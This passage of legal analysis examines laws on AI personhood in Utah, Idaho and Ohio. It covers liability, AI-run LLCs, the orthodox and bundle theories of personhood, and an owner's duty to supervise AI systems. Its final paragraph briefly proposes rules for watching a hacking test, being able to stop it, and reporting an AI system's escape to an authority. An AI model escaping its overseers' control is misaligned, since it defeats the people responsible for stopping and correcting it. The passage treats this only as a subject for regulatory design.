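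A ban on AI personhood does little about the problem Maynard describes. If a self-driving car hit a cyclist in Utah, the manufacturer could not make the car pay even without the ban, because the car is already an object. Utah's ban would not stop the manufacturer from arguing that nobody is liable because nobody could have foreseen what the software did. California's bar on the autonomy defence deals with part of this argument directly, without mentioning personhood.

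A ban could matter more if a court were about to recognise an AI system as a person. No American court seems close to doing so, given how firmly judges have rejected personhood claims for elephants. A later legislature could also repeal the ban.

Utah's law might have an effect if another state or country created AI persons. Chesterman expects that other states would probably recognise them, much as they recognise foreign companies. Utah's courts could not recognise them unless federal law required it. A foreign AI person could not then sue a customer in Utah, but a victim in Utah might also be unable to sue it, even if it held all the money. The victim would have to find a human or company to sue instead.

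The bans in Idaho and Utah do not clearly affect companies run by AI. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of such companies. The conflict may be smaller than she suggests, since the legal person is the company, not the AI. But someone could therefore obtain many of the practical effects of AI personhood in Idaho by forming an LLC for an AI to run.

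It is also unclear how many rights an AI system would need before it counted as a person. On what Liebman describes as the orthodox theory, anything that holds legal rights or duties is a person, so a statute giving an AI system a single right might violate Utah's ban. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of rights and duties, so a single right might not be enough. A cruelty law that placed duties only on owners would probably comply with the ban on either theory. Ohio's declaration that AI is nonsentient would be a greater obstacle to such a law, because sentience is the main reason for having one.

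### Whether the duty to supervise needs a ban

The Ohio bill's requirement that owners supervise their AI systems could work without the rest of the bill, because it does not depend on whether a system is sentient, married or able to hold property. Idaho and Utah have banned AI personhood without requiring anyone to supervise AI.

The duty could coexist with limited personhood. Children and employees are persons, yet parents and employers may be liable for failing to supervise them. A legislature that authorised Brensing's structure could likewise require the holding company to supervise the AI system and to pay for failing to do so.

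The best argument for combining a ban on AI personhood with an owner's duty to supervise is that the ban stops the owner from transferring that duty to an AI entity with no money. For example, a developer might try to make its model a legal person that owns itself, then claim that the model no longer has an owner to supervise it. Under Ohio's bill, this claim would fail because the model could not be a person. But the bill defines "owner" to include whoever created the system, so the claim would fail even without the ban. A legislature could also expressly prohibit transferring the duty to an AI entity.

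By itself, the clause would add only a little to existing negligence law. "Proper" oversight is no more specific than reasonable care, and under the bill a failure only "may" be negligent. A more useful version would state what oversight involves, such as monitoring a hacking test while it runs and being able to stop it. It would also name the authority owners must tell about an escape.
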